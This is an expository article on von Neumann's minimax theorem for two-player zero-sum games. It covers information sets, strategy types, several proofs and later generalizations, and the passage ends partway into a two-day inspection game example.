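# Von Neumann's minimax theorem and its extension to finite-horizon games with imperfect information

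## Two-player zero-sum games, strategies and information

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others do. Its oldest part concerns two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. John von Neumann proved the central theorem about such games in 1928: if both players may randomize, the largest expected payoff that one player can guarantee equals the smallest to which the opponent can limit that player. He proved it for games reduced to a single choice by each side, made without knowing the other's. Most real games last longer, and players may move in turn, hold cards that nobody else sees, and forget things they once knew. Determining whether the theorem still holds for these games requires precise definitions of what a player knows and what counts as a strategy.

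### Payoffs and the order of commitment

*Lectures on the Theory of Games* (Kuhn, 2003) starts from parlour games, in which each player receives an amount of money, the payoff, at the end of a play and wants only to make it as large as possible. A game is zero-sum if the players' payoffs always add up to zero. With two players, a single number therefore gives both payoffs: if player 1 receives 3, player 2 receives −3. By convention that number is player 1's payoff, so player 1 tries to make it large and player 2 tries to make it small. Where chance plays a part, both players care about the expected payoff, the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities.

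If each player chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, a table called the payoff matrix describes the whole game. It has a row for each choice of player 1 and a column for each choice of player 2, and each entry is the payoff to player 1. The standard small example is matching pennies, in which each player lays down a coin, heads or tails up. Player 1 wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ.

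| Player 1 \ Player 2 | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1 | −1 |
| Tails | −1 | 1 |

Suppose now that player 1 has to announce heads or tails before player 2 chooses. Player 2 picks the opposite side, and player 1 gets −1. If player 2 has to announce first, player 1 copies the announcement and gets 1. Endriss (2024) points out in *Zero-Sum Games* that the order of commitment changes player 1's payoff by 2 as long as neither player may randomize.

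### What each player can guarantee

Let X be the set of player 1's strategies, Y the set of player 2's strategies, and u(x, y) the expected payoff to player 1 when they use x and y. The security level of a strategy is the value of u when the opponent plays a best response to it. For a strategy x of player 1, this is the smallest u(x, y) over all y, and for a strategy y of player 2, it is the largest u(x, y) over all x.

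The maxmin value, max min u, is the highest security level that player 1 can reach, meaning the most player 1 can guarantee whatever player 2 does. The minmax value, min max u, is the lowest expected payoff to which player 2 can hold player 1. In matching pennies without randomization, the maxmin value is −1 and the minmax value is 1.

The maxmin value never exceeds the minmax value. The proof in the textbook *Game Theory, Alive* takes two lines. Pick any strategy x′ of player 1 and any strategy y′ of player 2. Then

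min over y of u(x′, y) ≤ u(x′, y′) ≤ max over x of u(x, y′),

because the smallest entry in a row is at most any entry of that row, and the largest entry in a column is at least any entry of that column. The inequality between the two ends holds for every x′ and every y′, so it still holds for the x′ that makes the left end largest and the y′ that makes the right end smallest:

max min u ≤ min max u.

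This argument holds for any kind of strategy, including rows of a table, lotteries over rows, and plans for an evening of poker. If X or Y is infinite, a largest or smallest number may not exist, and the least upper bound and greatest lower bound replace them. The inequality means that a player never does worse by choosing second, after seeing the strategy the other player has committed to.

The duality gap is the minmax value minus the maxmin value. In matching pennies without randomization, it is 2. When the gap is zero, the two values are equal, and this common number is the value of the game. The minimum and maximum over the same strategy sets can then be interchanged without changing the result.

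Some games have a value even without randomization. The lecture notes *Zero-sum games* give this one:

| Player 1 \ Player 2 | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 2 | −1 | −2 |
| M | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | −2 | −1 | 2 |

Player 1 gets at least 0 by playing M, and player 2 can hold player 1 to at most 0 by playing C. The value is therefore 0, and M and C together form a saddle point, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. The entry 0 is the smallest in its row and the largest in its column, and matching pennies has no entry with this property.

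### Game trees, information sets and memory

A table does not show the order of moves or what players learn during play, so game theorists use a game tree. As Farina (2024) describes it in *Foundations of extensive-form games*, play starts at the root, and at each branching point either a player or chance selects a branch. Every path ends in a payoff. Chance moves, such as shuffling a deck or rolling a die, have fixed probabilities that both players know.

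To represent what players do not know, we group each player's positions into information sets, each consisting of positions that the player to move cannot tell apart. The same actions must be available at every position in a set, since otherwise the player could use the available actions to distinguish the positions. Etessami (2016) stresses in his *AGTA* lectures that a player must also act in the same way at every position in the set.

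Matching pennies can be drawn as a tree in which player 1 first lays down a coin and keeps a hand over it. Player 2 then faces two possible positions, heads or tails under the hand, and both lie in one information set. The order of moves does not matter while the coin is covered, so the tree could equally well have player 2 at the root. If player 1 takes the hand away, the information set splits in two, and player 2 can respond to each side of the coin separately and win every time.

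A game has perfect information if every information set contains a single position, as in chess, and imperfect information otherwise.

Perfect recall requires the rules of a game to allow each player to "remember everything she knew at previous moves and all of her choices" (Kuhn 1953, quoted in Foo and Schipper 2025, *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness*). This can be checked on a game tree by listing the player's own actions on the way to each position. Farina requires the lists to be the same for any two positions in the same information set, since a player who remembered different actions could tell the positions apart. Actions at different information sets count as different even if they have the same name, so the lists also reflect what the player knew. The condition fails, for example, if a player puts a coin in one of two drawers and must later name the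 drawer without remembering the choice. The positions "coin on the left" and "coin on the right" are then in the same information set, although different actions led to them.

A poker player who remembers everything they have seen and done has perfect recall but not perfect information, because they cannot see the opponent's hand.

The last condition is that the game has a finite horizon, meaning that it ends after a known, bounded number of rounds. Kuhn calls the rule that ensures this a "stop rule". The nine squares limit the length of tic-tac-toe, and the rules against endless repetition limit the length of chess. Kuhn calls a game finite if it has a stop rule and only finitely many alternatives at each move. A duel in which each duelist may fire at any instant of a time interval is not finite, even if it ends quickly, because there are infinitely many instants to choose from.

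### Hidden moves and private information

Imperfect information means that a player does not see everything that has happened. Private information means that a player knows something the opponent does not and can still act on it. Matching pennies has imperfect information, but neither player has private information when choosing. Player 1 knows which side of the covered coin is up, but has no decision left in which to use that knowledge.

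In card games, private information usually comes from a chance move that only one player observes. In Farina's example of three-card poker, a dealer gives each player one card from a Jack, a Queen and a King. A player with the Queen can't tell whether the opponent has the Jack or the King, so both deals belong to the same information set. If the dealer also privately told player 1 the opponent's card, that set would split in two, and player 1 would know the full deal while player 2 would not. Private information can also build up during play without a dealer, when a player's earlier moves are hidden from the opponent.

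Games can also have incomplete information, which Nebel and Mattmüller define in *Game Theory* as uncertainty about the other players' payoffs. In the late 1960s, the economist John Harsanyi showed how to represent this uncertainty in a game tree by adding a chance move at the start that determines the payoffs and letting each player observe only part of the outcome.

A game from *Game Theory, Alive* has this form and is small enough to work out in full. A fair coin toss determines which of two payoff matrices applies.

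| | Heads: L | Heads: R | Tails: L | Tails: R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 8 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| D | 6 | 0 | 4 | 10 |

Player 1 sees the result of a coin toss and player 2 does not. Player 1 then chooses a row, U or D, and player 2 sees that choice before picking a column, L or R. After heads, U is better for player 1 than D in both columns, and after tails, D is better in both. But if player 1 always picks the better row, the choice reveals the toss. Player 2 then answers U with R and D with L, so the payoff is 2 after heads and 4 after tails, an average of 3. If player 1 ignores the coin and always plays D, the average is 5 whatever player 2 does. Private information doesn't help player 1 here, because every use of it informs player 2.

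### Pure, mixed and behaviour strategies

A pure strategy is a complete plan that names one action for every situation the player could distinguish. When there is only one simultaneous choice, a pure strategy is just a row or a column. In the coin game player 1 distinguishes heads from tails, so a pure strategy has two entries, for instance "U after heads, D after tails", or UD for short. Player 2 distinguishes the sight of U from the sight of D, and the plan "R after U, L after D" is RL. Each player has four such plans, and averaging over the coin gives the payoff for each pair:

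| Player 1 \ Player 2 | LL | LR | RL | RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UU | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| UD | 6 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| DU | 4 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| DD | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The plan DD has the highest security level of any row, 5. Player 2 can hold player 1 to 6 with a pure plan, but no lower. The game therefore has a duality gap of 1 over pure strategies.

A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies, from which the player draws once, before play begins. Player 2 can toss a private coin in advance and follow LL or RL with probability 1/2 each. Averaging those two columns gives 4.5, 4.5, 5 and 5 for player 1's four plans, so player 1's expected payoff is at most 5. This closes the gap, and the value is 5.

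A player using a behaviour strategy randomizes separately at each decision, given what he or she knows there. *Mixed and Behavioral Strategies*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, describes this as an independent coin toss at every information set. For example, player 2 could play L after D, and L or R with probability 1/2 each after U. In this game, that has the same effect as the mixture of LL and RL. Kuhn proved that every mixed strategy has an equivalent behaviour strategy if the player has perfect recall.

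Randomizing also closes the gap in matching pennies. If player 1 shows heads with probability p, the expected payoff is 2p − 1 against heads and 1 − 2p against tails. The smaller of these is highest at p = 1/2, where both are 0, and by the same calculation player 2 can hold player 1 to 0. Holzman (2023), in *The minimax property in infinite two-person win-lose games*, takes the player who commits second to know the probabilities in the other's mixed strategy but not how the coin landed. By von Neumann's theorem, committing second under this rule gives no advantage in any finite two-player zero-sum game.

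The minimax theorem can fail when players have infinitely many strategies. Holzman recalls a game in which both players name a positive integer and the larger number wins, with ties going to player 1. The payoff is 1 if player 1 wins and 0 otherwise. Whatever probabilities player 1 chooses, almost all of their weight lies below some bound, and player 2 can name a number above it. Player 1 therefore cannot guarantee an expected payoff above 0. By the same reasoning, player 2 cannot hold player 1's expected payoff below 1. The gap between these two values is 1, the largest possible, even though both players may randomize.

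A statement about the value of a game is thus incomplete unless it specifies the strategy sets. Enlarging player 1's strategy set can only raise the maxmin value or leave it unchanged, and enlarging player 2's can only lower the minmax value or leave it unchanged. Restricting either player's strategies, for example by forbidding randomization or memory, can make the two values differ where they were equal before. The questions for any zero-sum game are therefore over which strategies the minimum and maximum are exchanged, and whether equality holds.

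## One simultaneous choice and the theorem of 1928

Von Neumann proved in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* (1928) that minimum and maximum can always be interchanged when two players choose once, at the same time, from finitely many options, and both may randomize. He also showed how to rewrite any finite game as a single choice of that kind. Mathematicians have since found several quite different proofs. These rest on different assumptions, which matters for games outside the original setting.

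### The theorem for a payoff matrix

Take a payoff matrix with m rows for player 1 and n columns for player 2, and let a_ij be the payoff in row i and column j. A mixed strategy of player 1 is a list p of m probabilities that add up to 1, and a mixed strategy of player 2 is a list q of n such probabilities. The players draw independently, so row i and column j come up together with probability p_i q_j. The expected payoff u(p, q) is therefore the sum of p_i a_ij q_j over all i and j. The theorem for matrices is the equation

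max over p of min over q of u(p, q) = min over q of max over p of u(p, q).

One player has a strategy that reaches the maximum on the left, and the other has a strategy that reaches the minimum on the right. These strategies are optimal, and together they form a saddle point.

For an example, change one entry of matching pennies so that two heads pay 2 instead of 1.

| Player 1 \ Player 2 | Heads | Tails |
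|---|---|---|
| Heads | 2 | −1 |
| Tails | −1 | 1 |

The smallest entry in each row is −1, so the maxmin value over pure strategies is −1. The largest entries in the columns are 2 and 1, so the minmax value is 1 and the duality gap is 2.

Now let player 1 show heads with probability p. Checking this strategy against player 2's pure strategies is enough, because if player 2 randomizes, the payoff is a weighted average of the payoffs in the two columns and is never below the smaller one. Player 1's expected payoff is 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 against heads and −p + (1 − p) = 1 − 2p against tails.

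| p | Payoff against heads | Payoff against tails | Security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1/5 | −2/5 | 3/5 | −2/5 |
| 2/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | −1 | −1 |

The payoff against heads rises with p and the payoff against tails falls, so the security level is highest where they are equal, at p = 2/5, which guarantees player 1 a payoff of 1/5. The matrix is symmetric, so by the same calculation player 2 can hold player 1 to 1/5 by showing heads with probability 2/5. The value of the game is therefore 1/5.

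Player 1 shows heads less often than in ordinary matching pennies, although two heads now pay more. If player 1 still showed heads half the time, player 2 could always show tails and hold the expected payoff to 0.

### From a whole game to one choice

Von Neumann defined *Gesellschaftsspiele* (parlour games) broadly enough to include roulette, chess and bridge. *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem* (Kjeldsen, 2001) gives his definition. A game consists of a fixed number of events, each with finitely many possible outcomes. Chance decides some of them, with known probabilities, and the players decide the others. For each event that a player decides, the rules state who decides it and which earlier outcomes that player knows. When all the events are over, a formula gives the payoffs.

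Von Neumann then simplified this in three steps. He first replaced all of a player's decisions with a single choice of a complete plan. The plan already contains a response to everything the player might learn, so the player can choose it before the game starts, without knowing anything about the opponent's plan or the outcomes of chance. There are finitely many plans because there are finitely many situations and actions.

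The second step combines all the chance events into one lottery. Both players have already fixed their plans, so it makes no difference whether these events happen one after another or all at once. If there are z chance events with M1, M2, …, Mz outcomes, the lottery has M1 · M2 · … · Mz outcomes, each with a probability equal to the product of its component outcomes' probabilities. In the third step, von Neumann replaced the payoff for each pair of plans with its average over this lottery. The result is a table of these averages, with player 1's plans as rows and player 2's plans as columns.

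The coin game in the previous section became a table with four rows and four columns in this way.

It follows that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value over mixed strategies, even if it has hidden moves and private cards. The players do not need perfect recall, because each draws a whole plan once and then carries it out. However, the table can grow exponentially with the size of the game tree, as Orabona (2019) notes in the textbook *Online Learning*. A player with 20 information sets and two actions at each has 2^20 plans, more than a million.

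### Von Neumann's proof: exchanging one pair of coordinates

In 1928 von Neumann proved the theorem for more than matrices. His proof covers any continuous function f(x, y) with a property he called (K), where x and y are lists of nonnegative numbers, each with a sum of at most 1. Mixed strategies fit this description if we leave out the last probability in each list, since the others determine it. Property (K) requires that if f(x′, y) and f(x″, y) are both at least r, then f(x, y) is at least r for every x on the line segment between x′ and x″. The condition is reversed in y. For fixed x, if f is at most r at two values of y, it is at most r everywhere on the segment between them.

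Mathematicians now call such a function quasiconcave in x and quasiconvex in y. Every concave function is quasiconcave, and so is every increasing function of one variable, including those that are not concave, such as x³. The expected payoff of a matrix game is linear in each player's probabilities, so it has property (K). Kjeldsen shows that the 1928 theorem covers the wider class of quasiconcave-quasiconvex functions, although later accounts, including Holzman's, often describe it as a theorem about concave and convex functions.

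The proof begins by splitting the maximum over x into a chain of maxima over single coordinates. Player 1 first chooses x1 between 0 and 1, then x2 between 0 and whatever x1 has left over, and so on up to xM. Von Neumann split the minimum over y into single coordinates y1 to yN in the same way. The theorem then states that

max x1 … max xM min y1 … min yN f = min y1 … min yN max x1 … max xM f.

To get from the left side to the right, it is enough to move each minimum past each maximum, one neighbouring pair at a time, which takes M × N exchanges. Two facts make this possible:

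- If f is continuous and has property (K), then the function that remains after maximizing or minimizing over the last coordinate is also continuous and has property (K).
- For a continuous function of just two numbers x and y with property (K), the maximum and minimum can change places.

The second fact is the hard one to prove. Von Neumann looked for a saddle point by studying best responses. For a fixed x, player 2's best responses are the y that minimize f(x, y). This set contains its limit points because f is continuous, and it contains everything between any two of its members because of (K), so it is a closed interval. The same holds for player 1's best responses to a fixed y.

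For a given x, let D(x) be the set of points that player 1 can reach when player 2 chooses any best response y to x and player 1 then chooses any best response to y. Von Neumann showed that D(x) is a closed interval too. Suppose that it had a hole at some x′. Then for each of player 2's best responses y, the interval of player 1's replies would lie entirely to the left or entirely to the right of x′, and both cases would occur. Since player 2's best responses also form an interval, the two cases would meet at some y. By continuity, the interval of replies to that y would extend to both sides of x′ or touch it, so it would contain x′, which contradicts the assumption.

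He then used the same argument to find an x that lies in its own interval D(x). For the smallest possible x, D(x) cannot lie to the left of x, and for the largest it cannot lie to the right. Somewhere in between, intervals that lie to the right of their own x must meet intervals that lie to the left, and at that point x belongs to D(x). Some y is then a best response to x while x is a best response to y, so x and y form a saddle point.

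In the example with heads and tails, each player has one coordinate, the probability of heads, so a single exchange is enough. Let p be player 1's probability of heads. If p is below 2/5, player 2's best response is heads, and player 1's best response to heads is heads, so D(p) is the single point 1, to the right of p. If p is above 2/5, player 2's best response is tails, and player 1's best response to tails is tails, so D(p) is the single point 0, to the left of p. At p = 2/5 player 2 is indifferent, so every q is a best response and D(p) is the whole interval from 0 to 1. Therefore 2/5 is the only p that lies in D(p).

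The key condition is property (K), which rules out holes in the sets of best responses. A game in Orabona has no saddle point because it lacks this property. Player 1 picks x and player 2 picks y, both between −1 and 1, and the payoff to player 1 is (x − y)². If player 1 chooses first, player 2 picks the same number, so the maxmin value is 0. If player 2 chooses first, the best choice is 0 and player 1 responds with −1 or 1, so the minmax value is 1. Player 1's best responses to 0 are −1 and 1, but no number between them. In this game, a lottery closes the gap between the two values. If player 1 picks −1 or 1 with probability 1/2 each, the expected payoff against any y is 1 + y², which is at least 1.

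A point that belongs to the set assigned to it is a kind of fixed point, and some later writers read von Neumann's proof as an application of Brouwer's theorem that every continuous map of a ball into itself leaves at least one point unmoved. Kjeldsen finds no mention of fixed points in the 1928 paper. Von Neumann made the connection in a 1937 paper on an economy that grows at a constant rate. There he proved an extension of Brouwer's theorem and remarked that his economic problem was "oddly connected" with the one about games. Shizuo Kakutani later proved a fixed-point theorem for set-valued maps and, as *Kakutani's fixed point theorem in constructive mathematics* (2016) recounts, used it to give a simple proof of the minimax theorem.

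### Proofs from linear inequalities

For matrices, the theorem has a much shorter proof using linear inequalities. The French mathematician Jean Ville published the first such proof in 1938. The economist Oskar Morgenstern found it by chance in a library while he and von Neumann were writing *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), and they used a similar approach in the book.

Their proof treats each column of the payoff matrix as a point in m-dimensional space, with one dimension for each row. It adds the m unit vectors, which have a single entry 1 and zeros elsewhere, to these n points. Let C be the set of all weighted averages of all n + m points. The proof then splits into two cases.

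If the origin lies in C, then some weighted average of columns and unit vectors is zero in every row. The unit vectors' part of this average is nonnegative, so the weighted columns sum to at most zero in every row. The column weights cannot all be zero, and rescaling them gives a mixed strategy of player 2 that holds player 1's expected payoff to at most 0.

If the origin is not in C, some hyperplane (a flat surface) through the origin has all of C strictly on one side. Let w be the direction perpendicular to the hyperplane, pointing towards C. The unit vectors lie on that side, so every entry of w is positive, and rescaling w so that its entries sum to 1 gives a mixed strategy of player 1. The columns also lie on that side, so this strategy earns more than 0 against every column.

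In either case, the maxmin value cannot be below 0 while the minmax value is above 0. The same argument works for any number r in place of 0, because we can subtract r from every entry of the matrix. So no number lies strictly between the two values, and they must be equal.

In the example, the columns are the points (2, −1) and (−1, 1). The direction (2/5, 3/5) separates them from the origin, since its dot product is 1/5 with each column and positive with each unit vector, so the value is above 0. If we subtract 1/2 from every entry, player 2's mixture of 2/5 heads and 3/5 tails gives −3/10 in both rows, so the value of the original game is at most 1/2.

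Voorneveld (2024), in *Von Neumann's minimax theorem through Fourier-Motzkin elimination*, does without the geometry. Fourier–Motzkin elimination solves a system of linear inequalities by removing one unknown at a time. Each inequality that contains the unknown gives an upper or a lower bound on it, and the unknown can exist if and only if every lower bound is at most every upper bound. In the example, player 2 looks for a probability q of heads that holds player 1 to at most v. This requires

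3q − 1 ≤ v and 1 − 2q ≤ v,

besides 0 ≤ q ≤ 1. The first inequality gives q ≤ (1 + v)/3, and the second gives q ≥ (1 − v)/2. A suitable q exists only if (1 − v)/2 ≤ (1 + v)/3, which means v ≥ 1/5. The bounds 0 and 1 on q add nothing stricter, so 1/5 is the minmax value.

The elimination also yields player 1's strategy. To remove q, we multiplied the inequality for heads by 1/3 and the one for tails by 1/2 and added them. Rescaled to sum to 1, these multipliers become 2/5 and 3/5, which is player 1's optimal mixture. Voorneveld proves that for every matrix, the multipliers that give the tightest bound on v are nonnegative and, after rescaling, form a strategy with which player 1 guarantees that bound.

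The proof assumes that the payoff is linear in each player's probabilities and that there are finitely many rows and columns. It needs no continuity or limits, and it remains valid if all numbers are rational. A matrix with rational entries therefore has a rational value, and both players have optimal strategies with rational probabilities.

In 1946 Lynn Loomis found another short proof, by induction on the number of rows and columns. In *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality*, von Stengel (2023) recommends it for textbooks. Suppose player 1 has an optimal strategy that guarantees u and player 2 has one that guarantees v, with u ≤ v. If every row gives exactly v against player 2's strategy and every column gives exactly u against player 1's, then u = v. Otherwise, some row gives less than v or some column gives more than u, and the two cases are alike.

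In the row case, we delete the row. The smaller game has a value by induction, and this value is at most u because player 1 has lost an option. If it were below v, player 2 could mix a small amount of an optimal strategy for the smaller game into the original strategy. This would push every remaining row below v, and the deleted row would stay below v if the amount were small enough. Player 2 could then hold player 1 to less than v, which contradicts the choice of v. The smaller game's value is therefore at least v, so v ≤ u, and the two are equal.

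### Games and linear programs

A linear program is the problem of choosing nonnegative numbers x to maximize a weighted sum c·x, subject to linear inequalities Ax ≤ b. Every linear program has a dual, the problem of choosing nonnegative numbers y to minimize b·y, subject to yA ≥ c. If x and y are feasible, meaning that they satisfy these constraints, then c·x is at most b·y. The duality theorem of linear programming states that if both programs have feasible solutions, then c·x = b·y for some feasible x and y.

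Each player can find an optimal strategy by solving a linear program. Player 1 chooses a mixed strategy p to maximize v, subject to player 1's expected payoff being at least v in every column. Player 2 chooses a mixed strategy q to minimize v, subject to player 1's expected payoff being at most v in every row. The two programs are duals and both have feasible solutions, so the duality theorem gives the minimax theorem.

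Whether the converse holds took much longer to settle. In October 1947 George Dantzig, who was developing linear programming, explained his ideas to von Neumann. Von Neumann responded with a lecture on duality and conjectured that it was equivalent to his theorem on games. In 1951 Dantzig published a construction that turns a linear program and its dual into one game. Both players have the same options: one for each entry of y, one for each entry of x, and one extra option. The matrix is

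| | y | x | extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| **y** | 0 | A | −b |
| **x** | −Aᵀ | 0 | c |
| **extra** | bᵀ | −cᵀ | 0 |

where ᵀ marks a matrix or list with rows and columns exchanged. The game looks the same to both players, so its value is 0. Suppose an optimal strategy plays the extra option with probability t. If t is positive, dividing the other probabilities by t gives optimal solutions to both programs. If t is zero and the strategy yields strictly less than 0 in the last row, at least one of the programs has no feasible solution.

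Dantzig knew that this leaves one case open, in which t is zero and the last row gives exactly 0. Von Stengel gives a small example, the problem of maximizing x2 subject to x2 ≤ 1, where x1 and x2 are nonnegative. Since x1 appears in neither the objective nor the constraint x2 ≤ 1, its row and column in Dantzig's game consist of zeros. It is therefore optimal for both players to always choose x1, but the solution x2 = 1 cannot be found from these strategies.

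Assuming that some optimal strategy always avoids this case would make Dantzig's argument roughly circular. Von Stengel shows that the assumption amounts to a lemma of the mathematician Albert Tucker, which implies the duality theorem without using any game.

Ilan Adler repaired the proof in 2013. When an optimal strategy is uninformative, his method uses it to eliminate variables from the program and then solves a new game. It does this at most once per variable. Adler also gave a version that needs only one larger game. In 2022, Benjamin Brooks and Philip Reny constructed a different game whose solution directly gives either optimal solutions or a proof that none exist.

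Von Stengel's own repair keeps Dantzig's matrix and adds one row for player 1. The new row's entries are 1 in every column except the extra one, where the entry is −M for a sufficiently large M. In the instance above, we can take M = 3. Always choosing x1 is no longer optimal for player 2, because player 1 could then get 1 by playing the new row. Playing y, x2 and the extra option with probability 1/3 each is still optimal, since it gives 0 in all the old rows and −1/3 in the new one. Dividing these probabilities by t = 1/3 gives x2 = 1 and y = 1, the solutions of the two programs. If the value of the enlarged game is positive, player 1's optimal strategy proves that one of the programs has no feasible solution. The minimax theorem and the duality theorem thus each follow from the other.

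### Borel and the dispute of 1953

The French mathematician Émile Borel studied the same question before von Neumann. In notes published from 1921 on, he described pure and mixed strategies for symmetric games, in which both players have the same options and neither has an advantage. He asked whether a player could always choose probabilities that guarantee an even result against every opponent. According to Kjeldsen, Borel found in 1921 that this was possible with three pure strategies, and by 1923 he had found the same for five. He expected it to be impossible for larger numbers, and in 1926 he left the question open. Von Neumann wrote that he learned of these notes only while correcting the proofs of his own paper.

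In 1953 Maurice Fréchet, another French mathematician, had three of the notes translated and presented Borel as the initiator of game theory. He argued that proving the minimax theorem would have added little to Borel's achievement, since Minkowski, Farkas and others had already proved equivalent theorems about linear inequalities, and that von Neumann had "simply entered an open door". Von Neumann replied that he had felt "there was nothing worth publishing until the 'minimax theorem' was proved", and that the connection with linear inequalities had been far from obvious between 1921 and 1938.

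Kjeldsen largely supports him on this last point. The 1928 proof does not mention linear inequalities, and Ville was the first to publish the link. She also rejects the view that Borel was working on a different problem. In her account, he did not take von Neumann's step of considering both players' mixed strategies together, which leads to comparing the maxmin and minmax values.

### Two players who learn

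The minimax theorem also follows from a fact about learning. Suppose two players play the same matrix game for T rounds and adjust their mixed strategies as they go. Player 1's regret is the total that the best single strategy, chosen in hindsight, would have earned over all the rounds, minus the total player 1 actually earned. In the heads and tails example, suppose player 2 shows heads in four rounds out of ten. Always showing heads would then have earned player 1 a total of 4 · 2 − 6 = 2, and always showing tails would have earned −4 + 6 = 2. If player 1 earned only 1 in total, the regret is 1, or 0.1 per round. Player 2's regret is the amount by which the best single strategy, chosen in hindsight, would have reduced player 1's total.

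Orabona's proof uses one of the methods that keep regret small whatever the opponent does. After each round, the player changes the strategy a little in the direction that would have done better in that round. If this leads outside the set of mixed strategies, the player moves to the nearest point in the set. The steps become smaller over time. The total regret then grows no faster than the square root of T, so the regret per round goes to zero.

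Let w be the average payoff per round, R1 and R2 the two players' total regrets, and p̄ and q̄ the averages of the strategies they used. By the definition of player 1's regret, the best strategy against q̄ earns w + R1/T. This is at least the minmax value, because player 2 cannot hold player 1 below that value with any strategy, including q̄. In the same way, p̄ has a security level of w − R2/T, which is at most the maxmin value. Subtracting one from the other gives

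minmax value − maxmin value ≤ (R1 + R2)/T.

The left side does not depend on T, and the right side goes to zero as T grows. The gap is therefore at most zero, and since it is never negative, the two values are equal.

*Optimistic Online Learning in Symmetric Cone Games* (2025) credits this kind of proof to a 1999 paper by Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) points out that the regret bounds must hold even if an adversary chooses the payoffs. This is because each learner faces another learner whose behaviour is not restricted in advance.

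The argument also replaces the average payoff against q1, …, qT with the payoff against their average, q̄, which is exact if the payoff is linear. For functions that are concave in x and convex in y, the two quantities satisfy an inequality in the direction the proof needs, and Orabona proves the theorem for such functions on closed and bounded convex sets. Functions that are only quasiconcave in x and quasiconvex in y need not satisfy this inequality, so the learning proof does not cover all of von Neumann's 1928 theorem.

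It also provides a way to compute strategies. After T rounds, p̄ and q̄ are within (R1 + R2)/T of being optimal. If regret grows like the square root of T, playing a hundred times as many rounds reduces this bound to a tenth. Orabona also describes methods that shrink the bound in proportion to 1/T by having each player predict that the next round will resemble the last one. Programs that solve poker minimize regret separately at each information set of a game tree.

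The average strategies approach a solution, but the strategies in individual rounds may not. In Orabona's example, two learners repeatedly play a game with payoff (x − 5)(y − 5), where x and y lie between −10 and 10. Their average choices converge to the only saddle point, (5, 5), but the choices themselves never converge.

This proof uses repetition only to find the value of a game played once. In infinitely repeated games where players have private information, the two values can differ.

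### Convex sets, compact sets and the larger number

All the strategy sets in these proofs are convex, meaning that they contain every point between any two of their points. Calder (2025), in *An Elementary Proof of a Minimax Theorem*, gives an example in which one set is not convex and the maxmin and minmax values differ. Player 1 chooses x = −1 or x = 1, player 2 chooses any y between −1 and 1, and the payoff to player 1 is xy. The maxmin value is −1, because player 2 can answer any x with y = −x. The minmax value is 0, because player 2 can choose y = 0. This is matching pennies in which only player 2 may randomize. The gap between the two values is 2 when neither player may randomize, 1 when only player 2 may, and 0 when both may.

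Calder also gives a short proof for continuous functions f(x, y) that are concave in x and convex in y, on closed, bounded, convex sets. At a saddle point (x, y), f(x′, y) never exceeds f(x, y′) for any alternative choices x′ and y′. The proof measures how far a pair (x, y) is from being a saddle point by squaring the positive values of f(x′, y) − f(x, y′) and integrating them over all x′ and y′. This integral has a smallest value because the sets are closed and bounded. At a pair where it is smallest, a small step towards any other pair cannot reduce it. Averaging this condition over all possible steps, with suitable weights, produces terms that cancel in pairs. The smallest value is therefore zero, and the pair is a saddle point.

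This is a simplified case of a theorem by Ky Fan (1953), which also applies when one of the sets is unbounded. Maurice Sion's theorem of 1958 also generalizes the 1928 theorem. As stated in *Two characterizations of quasiconvexity* (2024), it requires only player 2's strategy set to be compact, which for sets in ordinary finite-dimensional space means closed and bounded. Player 1's set only has to be convex, so player 1 may have no optimal strategy, only strategies that guarantee payoffs as close as desired to the value. The payoff has to be quasiconcave in x and quasiconvex in y. It does not have to be continuous: as a function of x it may jump up at a point but not down, and as a function of y it may jump down but not up. *Sion's minimax theorem and the proximal point algorithm in Hadamard spaces* (2026) extends the result to certain curved spaces, in which shortest paths replace straight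 line segments.

In the game of naming the larger number from the previous section, the only condition that fails is compactness. The mixed strategies form a convex set and the expected payoff is linear, but the maxmin value is 0 and the minmax value is 1. The strategies "name 10", "name 100", "name 1000" and so on have no limit among the distributions over the integers, because the probability moves to ever larger numbers.

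Limiting one player is enough to restore equality, as Sion's theorem implies. If only player 2 is limited to numbers up to 100, player 1 names 100 and always wins, so the value is 1. If only player 1 has this limit, player 2 names 101 and the value is 0. If both have this limit, player 1 wins by naming 100, because ties go to player 1. The values of the finite games depend on which player has the higher limit, and they do not approach a common number as both limits grow.

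The learning proof fails for the same reason. After any number of rounds, each player would have done better to name a number larger than any the opponent used, so no method can guarantee that the regret per round goes to zero.

Holzman studies games with any number of pure strategies in which each outcome is a win or a loss. He proves that the maxmin and minmax values are equal in such a game and in every smaller game obtained by removing strategies if and only if none of these games is a copy of the larger-number game. He also gives a condition that guarantees equality when each player has a countably infinite list of strategies. The condition applies after adding to player 1's options every strategy that wins only where some existing strategy also wins, which does not change what either player can achieve. In this enlarged game, for every infinite sequence of player 1's strategies in which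 each wins wherever the previous one wins, there must be a strategy that wins wherever any of them does. The larger-number game would meet this condition only if player 1 could name infinity.

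## An inspection game with a public record

Applying von Neumann's theorem to a table of complete plans proves that a game of several rounds has a value, but the table soon becomes too large to write down. If the players choose simultaneously in each round and then see everything that happened, a much shorter method is to solve the last round first and work back to the start, exchanging minimum and maximum one round at a time.

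### Two days and one inspection

A violator (player 1) has two days in which to commit one forbidden act, such as a banned weapons test. An inspector (player 2) can inspect on only one day. Each day, both choose simultaneously, and at the end of the first day both see whether the inspector has used the inspection. The violator gets 1 for an uncaught violation, −1 if the inspector catches it, and 0 for never violating.

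Suppose the violator waited on day one. If the inspector has already used the inspection, the violator can act safely on day two and get 1. If it is still available, the inspector uses it, since saving it has no benefit, and the violator does best to stay idle, getting 0. We can put these day-two values into a table for day one.

| Violator \ Inspector | Inspect | Don't inspect |
|---|---|---|
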